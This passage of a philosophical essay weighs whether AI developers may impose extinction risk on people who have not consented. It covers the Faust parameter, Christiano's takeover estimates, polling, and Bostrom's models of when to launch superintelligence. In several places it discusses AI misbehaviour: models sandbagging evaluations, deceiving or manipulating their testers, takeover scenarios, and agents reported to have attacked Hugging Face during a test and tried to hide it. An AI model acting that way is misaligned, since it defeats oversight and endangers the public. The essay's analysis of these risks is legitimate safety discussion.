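Developers could wrong people who come to no harm. If a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, almost everyone would say that he wronged her, even if the gun does not fire and she never finds out. Clifford similarly held that the owner of the rotten ship would be to blame even if it arrived safely.

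Philosophers disagree more about what can justify a risk that people haven't accepted.

### Why we accept some risks

If each of us had a right against every risk that other people create, nobody could drive. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, roughly one American in 8,500, including pedestrians. Even tiny risks would violate such a right. Häggström points out that crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He would not object to a taxi manoeuvre with a fatal risk of 10⁻³⁰.

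T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives a famous example against adding up everyone's gains and losses and allowing whatever produces the best total. Equipment has fallen on a worker at a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. If the viewers' small pleasures can be added together, then with enough viewers they outweigh his pain, and the station should leave him there until the match ends. Most of us think it should free him at once, however many people are watching.

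The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a position between these extremes. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, but lets other considerations override it. In his view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test because you and I endanger each other, but we both get to travel and benefit from ambulances and deliveries. A factory that poisons a village to make cheap goods for a distant city fails, even if the city gains more than the village loses.

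Frontier AI research clearly does badly on equity. A few thousand people create the risk, and the other eight billion have no comparable way to endanger them in return and little say in the size of the risk. The companies could make this fairer by sharing their profits, but nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction. It is harder to say whether the research works to each person's advantage, because that depends on how large the risk is and what she gets for it. A farmer who never goes online bears the same risk as a shareholder in San Francisco but can expect to gain much less.

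Under Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, a principle is acceptable only if no one can reasonably reject it. Each person objects only on her own behalf, so the television viewers can't pool their complaints. This is hard to apply to risk, because the complaints of the people who will in fact die on the roads far outweigh anyone else's wish to travel, and driving is forbidden again. Johann Frick and some other contractualists therefore ask what objection each person could raise beforehand, knowing only her chances. On this view, most people could not reasonably reject a small risk of death on the road in exchange for a lifetime of travel.

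A healthy woman of twenty can reasonably reject a principle that lets developers run a 10% risk of killing everyone in order to have superintelligence a few years sooner. Developers could instead wait until they have shown that the risk is small, and she would still get most of the benefits. A man dying of a disease that AI might cure could object to waiting. His objection is serious, but he can't reasonably expect her to accept a 10% chance of death for his sake. If the risk were one in a million, she would have little to complain about and his objection would probably prevail. The strength of the case against the research therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk.

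### The Faust parameter

Häggström first considers a one-in-a-million chance that a model will kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks is a lot for a single product. But he doesn't treat this as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about when such calculations are valid.

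Counting future generations would make the sum much larger. If there will be 10¹⁶ future people, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same one-in-a-million risk comes to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy for this argument but now considers it an impractical detour. He sees no need to argue about people a million years from now if AI might kill you and your family by 2030.

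The figure of 8,000 expected deaths can also describe two very different situations. If everyone took a drug that killed one in a million people, about 8,000 would die, and doctors would notice and withdraw it. An AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would almost certainly kill nobody. Each person's chance of death is the same in both cases, so someone who cares only about that has no reason to prefer one to the other. But if the AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the disaster or put it right, which seems to me a good reason to count the AI risk as worse.

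The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working at OpenAI on making its models safer when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström describes the parameter more broadly, as the level of extinction risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

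Some readers thought Aaronson was predicting a 2% chance of catastrophe. Two weeks later he explained that he had not been, but he then gave a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

Aaronson may be willing to accept a 2% chance of death to learn how the universe began, a figure he calls his Faust parameter. Faust risked only his own soul, but a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths, mostly of people who have other priorities. Aaronson's willingness to accept that risk does not give him or anyone else the right to impose it on people who would refuse. If everyone had to agree, the limit would be the lowest Faust parameter in the world, which is probably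 zero.

Häggström also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If a 2% risk of catastrophe is acceptable for GPT-5, it seems equally acceptable for GPT-6, the next Claude and the next Gemini. Over 35 such releases, the chance of catastrophe is about 51% (1 − 0.98³⁵). To keep the total at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that each release carries a new 2% risk even if all the earlier ones went well. If the danger depended mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether current alignment methods work, each safe release would be evidence that they do, and the later risks would be smaller. But later models are also more capable, and a method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one, so a record of safe releases is less reassuring than it looks. Either way, a limit on risk should cover a whole programme of development,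 including all the companies taking part, instead of starting again with each model.

### Estimates in 2026

Some well-placed people now put the risk far above 2%. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he wrote at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

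Christiano went further in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that any individual, including himself or Donald Trump, would be as powerless to stop them as one person facing the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but a takeover is not the same as extinction.

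He gave more figures in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes another figure from the lectures. The figures are easy to confuse because they concern different outcomes, periods and assumptions.

| Outcome | Period | Assumption | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Three years | Developers go as fast as possible | About 50% |
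| Takeover | One year | None stated | More like 10% than 1% |
| Takeover | One year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| People are dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of misaligned AI | One year | None stated | Perhaps 20% |

The estimates for takeover are roughly consistent. A 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year if spread evenly, and Christiano thinks much of the danger lies later in the period. Wilkins applies the coin flip to "the next year or so", which is considerably more alarming than what Wells reports.

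If a takeover would kill half of all people, a 10% chance of takeover would give each person a 5% chance of death within a year, more than 400 times an American's annual risk of dying on the roads. Even if Christiano's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would be more than 40 times that of dying on the roads.

Christiano was giving his own judgements as a private citizen. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. Median estimates for extinction itself are often around 5%. The researchers answered in 2023, before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers.

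Someone can accept figures like these without wanting a permanent ban. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share his view.

### The burden of proof

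Häggström places the burden of proof on developers and thinks they currently can't meet it. Developers rely mainly on evaluations, or "evals", which test a model for dangerous abilities. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, testers rated a model's risk in four areas: cybersecurity, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomous action. The worst of the four became the model's overall rating and determined whether OpenAI could release it.

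He sees several problems with this. Testers can try only a small fraction of the situations a model will meet, and users were still discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. A clever model might also hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The results are then trustworthy only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive its testers, which is one of the things they are trying to find out. Finally, a company has to run a model to test it, so a model that is dangerously good at manipulating people can manipulate the testers first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an eval, which supports this last worry.

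A test can be good at revealing danger even if it can't establish safety, so Häggström goes too far in calling the procedure largely circular and therefore, strictly speaking, useless. If a model attacks another company during a test, its developers have excellent evidence against releasing it. Perfect behaviour is weaker evidence for release, because a deceptive model might behave just as well as a safe one.

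If no available test can show that a powerful model is safe, requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban until somebody invents better tests. It is reasonable to demand more proof when the worst outcome is larger and nobody can recover from it. Critics may reply that nobody could have proved the first railway safe either, but a train crash kills only the people on or near the train, and engineers can study the wreckage and build safer trains. American nuclear regulators, for example, look for a chance of severe core damage below about one in 10,000 a year for each reactor, even though a reactor accident cannot kill everyone. AI companies have published no comparable figure for human extinction, and their own leaders' public estimates are in whole percentages.

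### What consent would require

A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent before operating, and the patient can refuse. Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman likewise needs his informed consent before risking his life. The nearest case he finds in the literature is geoengineering. If somebody deliberately altered the climate, for instance by spraying particles that reflect sunlight, nobody on Earth could avoid the effects.

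A right to refuse would give every person a veto. One objector among eight billion could stop any project that affected everyone, and much of the technological progress that has made people richer would have been impossible. But Hansson argues that anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A veto would also be impossible to apply consistently, because a pause affects everyone too. If a healthy person could veto the research, a patient waiting for a cure could veto the pause.

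When people ask what gave OpenAI the right to release its models, Aaronson replies that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs permission to introduce the printing press, electricity, cars or the internet. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a technology needs consent merely because it will change society. Häggström comes close to this view when he argues that even a safe superintelligence would need democratic approval, because it would upend every part of the labour market. But Aaronson's reply is weak against the argument about death. Cars have killed millions of people, but governments could respond to the early deaths with speed limits, licences and seat belts.

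Häggström concludes that the companies need collective consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood it. He wrote that none of these conditions were met in August 2025. The American midterm elections of November 2026 came closer, but the parties offered voters little choice on AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% thought neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Congress had passed no law on AI, and Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

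Real democratic consent would have to be more specific. Voters or their representatives would need a definite proposal to accept or reject, with independent estimates of its risks and benefits and an account of the alternatives. They would also need the power to stop the work later if the estimates became less favorable, and other countries would need some part in the decision. Even then, the losing minority would not have agreed to the risk. The vote would give the decision roughly the legitimacy that a democratic decision to go to war can have, but the decision could still be wrong, as some wars are despite majority support.

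People can't give this consent by using AI products. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but someone who stops using one faces the same danger as before, so her use of it is not evidence that she accepts the danger.

### What the polls asked

Polls can't replace a vote, but they are evidence of what people would say if asked. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, ran the recent poll that dealt most directly with superintelligence, surveying 1,000 registered US voters at the end of September 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that the pollsters defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of the respondents, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Most respondents to the Future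 of Life Institute's 2025 poll also opposed building it, but only until scientists agreed that it was safe.

Other pollsters asked about AI in general. The AP-NORC poll that Labow describes questioned 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Democrats were more worried about the pace than Republicans, by 76% to 54%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

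Although a majority opposes a rapid advance in AI, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow its development but not stop it. The issue may also be becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

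Small changes in wording can shift poll results like these by many points, and few respondents will have thought for long about superintelligence. The polls are therefore weak evidence that the public supports a particular treaty. This matters less here, because the argument only requires that people have not agreed to the risk, and a population that mostly opposes building superintelligence has not agreed to it. A more useful poll would ask people for their Faust parameter, meaning how much risk they would accept, for what benefit, and compared with how long a wait.

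### Guesses, other dangers and present harms

Many people reject the whole argument because the probabilities are guesses. Aaronson admits that if he tried to justify his own, he would end up with "made-up numbers". In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues recall a Buddhist tale in which a hare, hit on the head by a falling fruit, decides that the world is ending and starts a stampede. They point out that nobody can forecast extinction from AI the way insurers or astronomers forecast other disasters, because there are no past cases to count.

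The precise figures do deserve little trust. But if a taxi driver said he had no idea whether the chance of a crash on a bridge was 0.1% or 20%, his passengers would have even more reason not to cross. Errors in the estimates matter only if they are large enough to change the decision. If the most we should accept is a 2% risk, a median estimate of 5% need only be two and a half times too high to change it, which is entirely possible. If the most we should accept is one in a million, the estimate would have to be 50,000 times too high. The argument is therefore robust for people who would tolerate very little risk, but quite fragile for those who, like Aaronson, would tolerate more.

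An invented disaster is not grounds for stopping a project. Engineers would be right to ignore someone who claimed that a new bridge would anger the gods. People who fear AI can at least describe how the disaster would happen and point to AI agents that have already deceived and attacked people. They also include many of the people building the technology, who have reasons to play the danger down.

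A second objection is that holding back AI is also dangerous. Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even without AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and other threats, and he hopes AI can help with them. He also recalls the campaigners against nuclear power, who were sure they were saving the world but in his view made it more dependent on fossil fuels. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and warns that a pause might frighten investors and be very hard to reverse.

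We can roughly compare these dangers. Suppose other threats have a 10% chance of ending humanity in the next century, or about 1% per decade, and that a superintelligence we could control would remove them. If ten years of safety research would cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, waiting would leave a total risk of about 6%, so we should wait. If it would cut the risk only from 2% to 1.5%, the total after waiting would be about 2.5%, and we would be safer building now. So the objection succeeds if the risk from AI is already low or more time would do little to reduce it. Developers who put the risk at 10% or more can use this objection only if they also think waiting would hardly help. People who are already ill have a more personal reason to fear delay, which this calculation leaves out.

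Jecker and colleagues also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is causing now, especially to people who are already disadvantaged. They criticise longtermists for neglecting present people, and add that extinction does not wrong the people it prevents from existing. But the argument from consent is about people alive today, so it still applies even if we owe nothing to future generations. Jecker and colleagues do want the risk of extinction taken seriously, along with other problems.

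By the same argument, some of those present harms are wrong. If a company uses an unreliable program to screen job applicants, an applicant it wrongly rejects has borne a risk she never accepted, mainly for the company's benefit. By Hansson's test, she has a complaint against the company whether or not AI ever threatens anyone's life.

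## The moral cost of delay

Someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure has a complaint against anyone who slows AI down, because he may die while he waits. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, postponing it has victims too, even though nobody can name them. This is probably the best argument against slowing capability research. It doesn't depend on trusting AI companies or, in its boldest form, on the risk from AI being small.

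*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the argument in the most detail. Bostrom replies to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since illness or old age will kill nearly all of us within a few decades.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares our choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a bypass. He prefers this to the critics' frequent comparison with Russian roulette because nobody is safe now, whereas a roulette player can put the gun down and be safe. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months. He may die on the operating table, but if he survives he can expect many more years in better health. He could also wait for a more skilful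 surgeon, and risk dying first.

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we choose. In practice, he counts only people alive today. An impersonal view would also count future lives that may or may not come to exist, but he leaves that view for later work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence under our control could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any given year. Someone who faced that risk for life would live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

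(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, the average person could expect 140 more years, three and a half times the 40 she can expect now.

The limit on acceptable risk is so high because the potential gain in years of life is so large. If superintelligence raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%. Even 33% is several times the roughly 5% chance of extinction that the median AI researcher gives. Someone who rejects the 1,400-year figure but accepts the rest of the model can therefore still prefer launching now to never launching.

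That is not yet an argument against a pause, because most people who want one would be willing to build superintelligence later, once it was safer.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall while safety researchers work. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch (one in 40) and one in 1,400 each year after a successful one. If the starting risk is *p*₀ and falls continuously at a rate *r*, the best time to launch is

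*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now.

The idea behind the formula is simple. Waiting a year gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, so when the risk from AI is small, waiting is worthwhile only if the year's safety work lowers that risk by nearly 2.5 percentage points. When the risk is large, a smaller cut is enough, because someone who dies waiting loses nothing if the launch would have killed him anyway. The cut has to exceed about 1.2 points at a risk of 50%, and only about 0.4 points at 80%. These are some of Bostrom's results:

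| Share of the remaining risk that each year's work removes | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |
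| 99% | Wait 6 months | Wait 10 months | Wait 12 months | Wait 1.1 years |

In the model, very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. Suppose the risk that a launch kills everybody starts at 50%. If researchers can remove only 1% of that risk a year, the first year lowers it to 49.5%, which is too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. If they can remove 99% a year, the risk falls to half a percent within a year, and further waiting gains almost nothing. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes. At 10% a year, the best choice is to wait 9.4 years and then launch, even though the risk is still about 19%.

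Bostrom finds that several refinements to his model do not overturn its basic pattern, which is true when safety progress is fast. With a starting risk of 50% and half the remaining risk removed each year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years. With only 1% removed each year, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on assumptions about what people value. In the basic model, it is best to launch now. If we care 3% less about each successive year, it is best to wait 29 years. If we also assume that life after the launch would be twice as good, it is again best to launch now. If we further assume that people value extra years less the more they already have, the best wait is 4.4 years.

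The model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. A death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year, whereas the real number is about 62 million, because most people alive today are fairly young. Bostrom's constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the first few years. With the real rate of about 0.8% in his formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but the case for hurrying is clearly weaker than it appears from the table.

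### A short pause at the end

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until artificial general intelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on it. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom therefore assumes a burst of progress when a system is ready but not yet in wide use. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the year after that, and much more slowly from then on.

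In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5% a year. The best pause once the system exists is about nine months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If developers could also hurry, the best plan in both cases would be to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would speed up most of the capability research that campaigners want to slow, and pause only once AGI exists.

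Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in his results because he assumed that progress slows down at those points. They illustrate his idea but are not evidence for it. The idea is plausible, and Dario Amodei likewise thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. But it depends on researchers being able to study a finished system safely, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a system can do serious harm during testing, some of the danger comes before the pause that is supposed to reduce it.

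Bostrom also considers letting test results decide the launch date. In his model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so developers launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. This is a sensible way to use evidence if the results are reliable, but a system that could deceive its testers would pass the tests and be launched early.

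Bostrom's advice also depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive. Someone who agrees with Paul Christiano that AI may take over within three years could accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and conclude that it is nearly time to slow down.

### Bad pauses

Bostrom states that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the launch date, and a badly designed pause might be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where fewer outsiders would see it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while large training runs were on hold, and capabilities could then jump when the pause ended, leaving society no time to adapt. Enforcing a global ban might require a system of control that outlasted its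 purpose, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

He is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, and it needs no new authority to enforce it. However, he thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead. He also sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

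These are serious problems, but no single pause would have all of them. The same ban could not both drive the work to less careful countries and end AI development forever, because the first requires a ban that countries can easily evade and the second requires one they cannot. Some of the problems would also affect the late pause that Bostrom prefers. When a company has a finished system that might cure cancer, the pressure to release it will be greater than ever, and anyone who hopes to stop the release will need to have the means in place already.

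### The break-even point

We can estimate the toll of a delay without Bostrom's formula. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to 62 million a year, or 0.8% of humanity. If every life counts equally, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives on average, more than the 62 million lost during the delay, but reducing it only to 9.5% would save 40 million, which is too few to justify waiting.

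To justify a year's pause, the work done in that year has to remove about four-fifths of the danger for someone who puts the risk at 1%, while less than a fiftieth is enough for someone who puts it at 50%. People who disagree about a pause may therefore share all their values and differ only in their estimates of the risk.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The most important is that a successful superintelligence would end all those deaths at once, which is wrong because new treatments need trials and factories. Most of the people who died during the year of delay would have died anyway. Delay would still push back every later cure by a year, so the loss would fall on people who died just before a cure reached them. That loss would add up to 62 million lives only if superintelligence eventually prevented nearly all deaths and slower medical research would not have found the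 same cures by then. If superintelligence eventually prevented half of all deaths, the break-even point would be 0.4 points.

Counting lives equally also treats the death of a ninety-year-old woman as a loss equal to the death of a child. That is reasonable if both could have lived another thousand years. But if AI gave the people it saved only ten more years each, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even point counted in years of life would be about 0.2 points. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the other benefits superintelligence might bring the living, such as ending poverty, which would make waiting more harmful.

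People also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so she gains from a one-year delay that lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points. For an 85-year-old man with a 10% chance of dying that year, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If we give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many moral theories do, the best launch date is earlier.

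He considers the reply that people who have reached about seventy have already had a full life, which would favour the young and a later date. He rejects it because the illness and loneliness common in old age are part of why old people get little from extra years, and superintelligence might change that. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

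### People who do not exist yet

All these calculations leave out future generations. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) uses the example of Lucia and Leo, who never meet. If they had met, Linda would have been born and had a happy life. On a person-affecting view, of the kind the philosophers Jan Narveson and Melinda Roberts defend, the world is no worse without Linda, because nobody has missed out. On many impersonal views, the world would have been better with her in it.

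Extinction would prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived after us. On a person-affecting view, this adds nothing to the badness of eight billion deaths, but on an impersonal view it may be by far the largest part of the loss.

Bostrom argued from the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that there could eventually be far more than 10²³ human lives if our descendants spread through space. He therefore thought lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so starting to spread ten million years late would lose a civilisation less than 1% of its time, while extinction would lose it all. The deaths of people alive today hardly affect this calculation, since cutting the risk by one part in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) would be worth 100 million lives.

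An impersonal view does not favour waiting forever, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Suppose other threats have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and superintelligence would remove them. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. If we count only the living, and include their deaths from both illness and those other threats, it has to cut the risk by more than about 0.9 points.

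Whether to support a delay that falls between these figures depends on which view one holds. Consider a two-year pause that lowers the risk by one point. Among people alive today, it would save 80 million lives on average and lose 124 million. Someone who counts only those people should therefore oppose the pause, while someone who counts all future lives should support it, even if they agree on every fact about AI.

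Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose a couple could conceive a child now, who would have a painful illness, or wait a month and conceive a healthy one. The healthy child would be a different person, so on the person-affecting view, which counts only people who will exist anyway, the parents have no reason to wait for the child's sake. This is called the non-identity problem. Elliott Thornley, in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024), argues that every possible version of the person-affecting view has trouble with such cases, and suggests that governments should therefore do more to prevent extinction this century. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, he raises another difficulty, based on imaginary cases in which one person splits into two.

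But if 10²³ future lives each count as much as ours, it would be right to let everyone now alive die, provided others took their place, to cut the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion. Hardly anyone believes that. Giving future people less weight doesn't help much, because even if each counted for a billionth as much as a living person, together they would still outweigh us more than ten thousand times over.

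A more moderate view is that human extinction would be a great loss beyond the deaths it involved, but not an unlimited one. Someone who thought this further loss was as bad as the deaths themselves would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points. I suspect this is closer to what most people believe than the position in either of Bostrom's papers.

### Barnett's case against delay

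In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett of Mechanize defends speeding AI up by appealing to faster medical progress and greater prosperity for the billions of people alive now. His argument does not rely on a lifespan of 1,400 years. He thinks nobody can predict how a policy will affect the next billion years, since experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty years.

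He also argues that AI differs from an asteroid, which might kill us and leave the Earth without any intelligent life. Machines that killed us would presumably survive, build a civilisation of their own and perhaps spread through space. That would be a disaster for eight billion people, but it would not leave the universe empty. If he is right, the huge numbers in "Astronomical Waste" are no longer a reason for caution, and we have to compare the eight billion people AI might kill with the billions it might save.

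This is a strong argument against anyone who values intelligent life of any kind. It is weaker if we are unsure whether the machines would be conscious, or whether anything good would happen in their civilisation. If there is a 50% chance that their future would be worthless, the expected loss of future value falls by half, and half of 10²³ is still enormous. Barnett replies that delay would also have to improve the far future permanently, not merely postpone the day when machines take over. But alignment research aims to improve it permanently, since a superintelligence that shared our goals might pass them on.

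Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both judgments fit the break-even figure. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die during the ten-year delay, while lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth 80 million lives.

His opposition to a pause depends on two factual claims, that extinction is very unlikely and that waiting would hardly reduce the risk. He points out that people made aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia safer mainly by using them and correcting what went wrong. In January 2026 he wrote that the idea that AI systems were hiding bad intentions had no real support beyond being logically possible. Six months later, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their attack on Hugging Face. This is some evidence for the idea, though it does not prove that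 the agents' ordinary good behaviour is an act.

### Gambling with everyone

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in his models can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain. In the second case, 7.76 billion people die so that 240 million can live for 1,400 years, which gives 336 billion years of life in total. If everybody lived another 40 years, the total would be 320 billion. The killing is therefore an improvement by the standard of his simplest model, though almost anyone else would call it the worst crime in history.

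Anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should think the gamble even worse than the massacre, because the massacre's 240 million survivors could have children. The objection also applies to less extreme cases. Launching at the 19% risk in the example above is equivalent to killing 1.5 billion people.

Bostrom's simplest model shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models also account for people's reluctance to gamble. He notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. Choosing victims and killing them is worse than developing a technology that may go wrong, as a defender could point out, but the models leave out such moral differences. A defense of launching that relies on these differences therefore can't rest on the models alone.

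One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose that in 1400 an alchemist had offered humanity an elixir with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of letting them live for 1,400 years, which would have raised their life expectancy to 140 years. If they had accepted, we would very probably not exist. Drinking it may have been in their own interest, but most of us are glad they never had the chance.

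### Killing and letting die

In Bostrom's models, a death from cancer and a death caused by a rogue AI are the same loss, but most people judge them differently. A surgeon with no organs for five dying patients lets them die. If she killed a healthy visitor and gave them his organs, she would be a murderer, even though fewer people would die. Developers whose system killed everyone would not have intended it, so they would be more like reckless drivers than the surgeon, but they would still have killed people who might otherwise have lived for decades. If we count killing someone as ten times as bad as failing to save him, a year's delay needs to lower the risk of such a catastrophe by only 0.08 percentage points to be justified.

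Opponents of a pause can reply that a ban is more than a failure to help. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has killed nobody, but a man who blocks an ambulance is partly responsible if the patient dies. A government that forbids a company to develop a cure seems more like the man who blocks the ambulance. A compulsory ban therefore needs a stronger justification than a company's own decision to wait.

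However, a police officer who stops an ambulance from driving through a crowd has not murdered the patient. Whether a government that bans research is more like the officer or the man blocking the road depends on how dangerous the research is. The distinction between killing and letting die can therefore lower the break-even point, but it can't replace an estimate of the risk.

### Medicine without superintelligence

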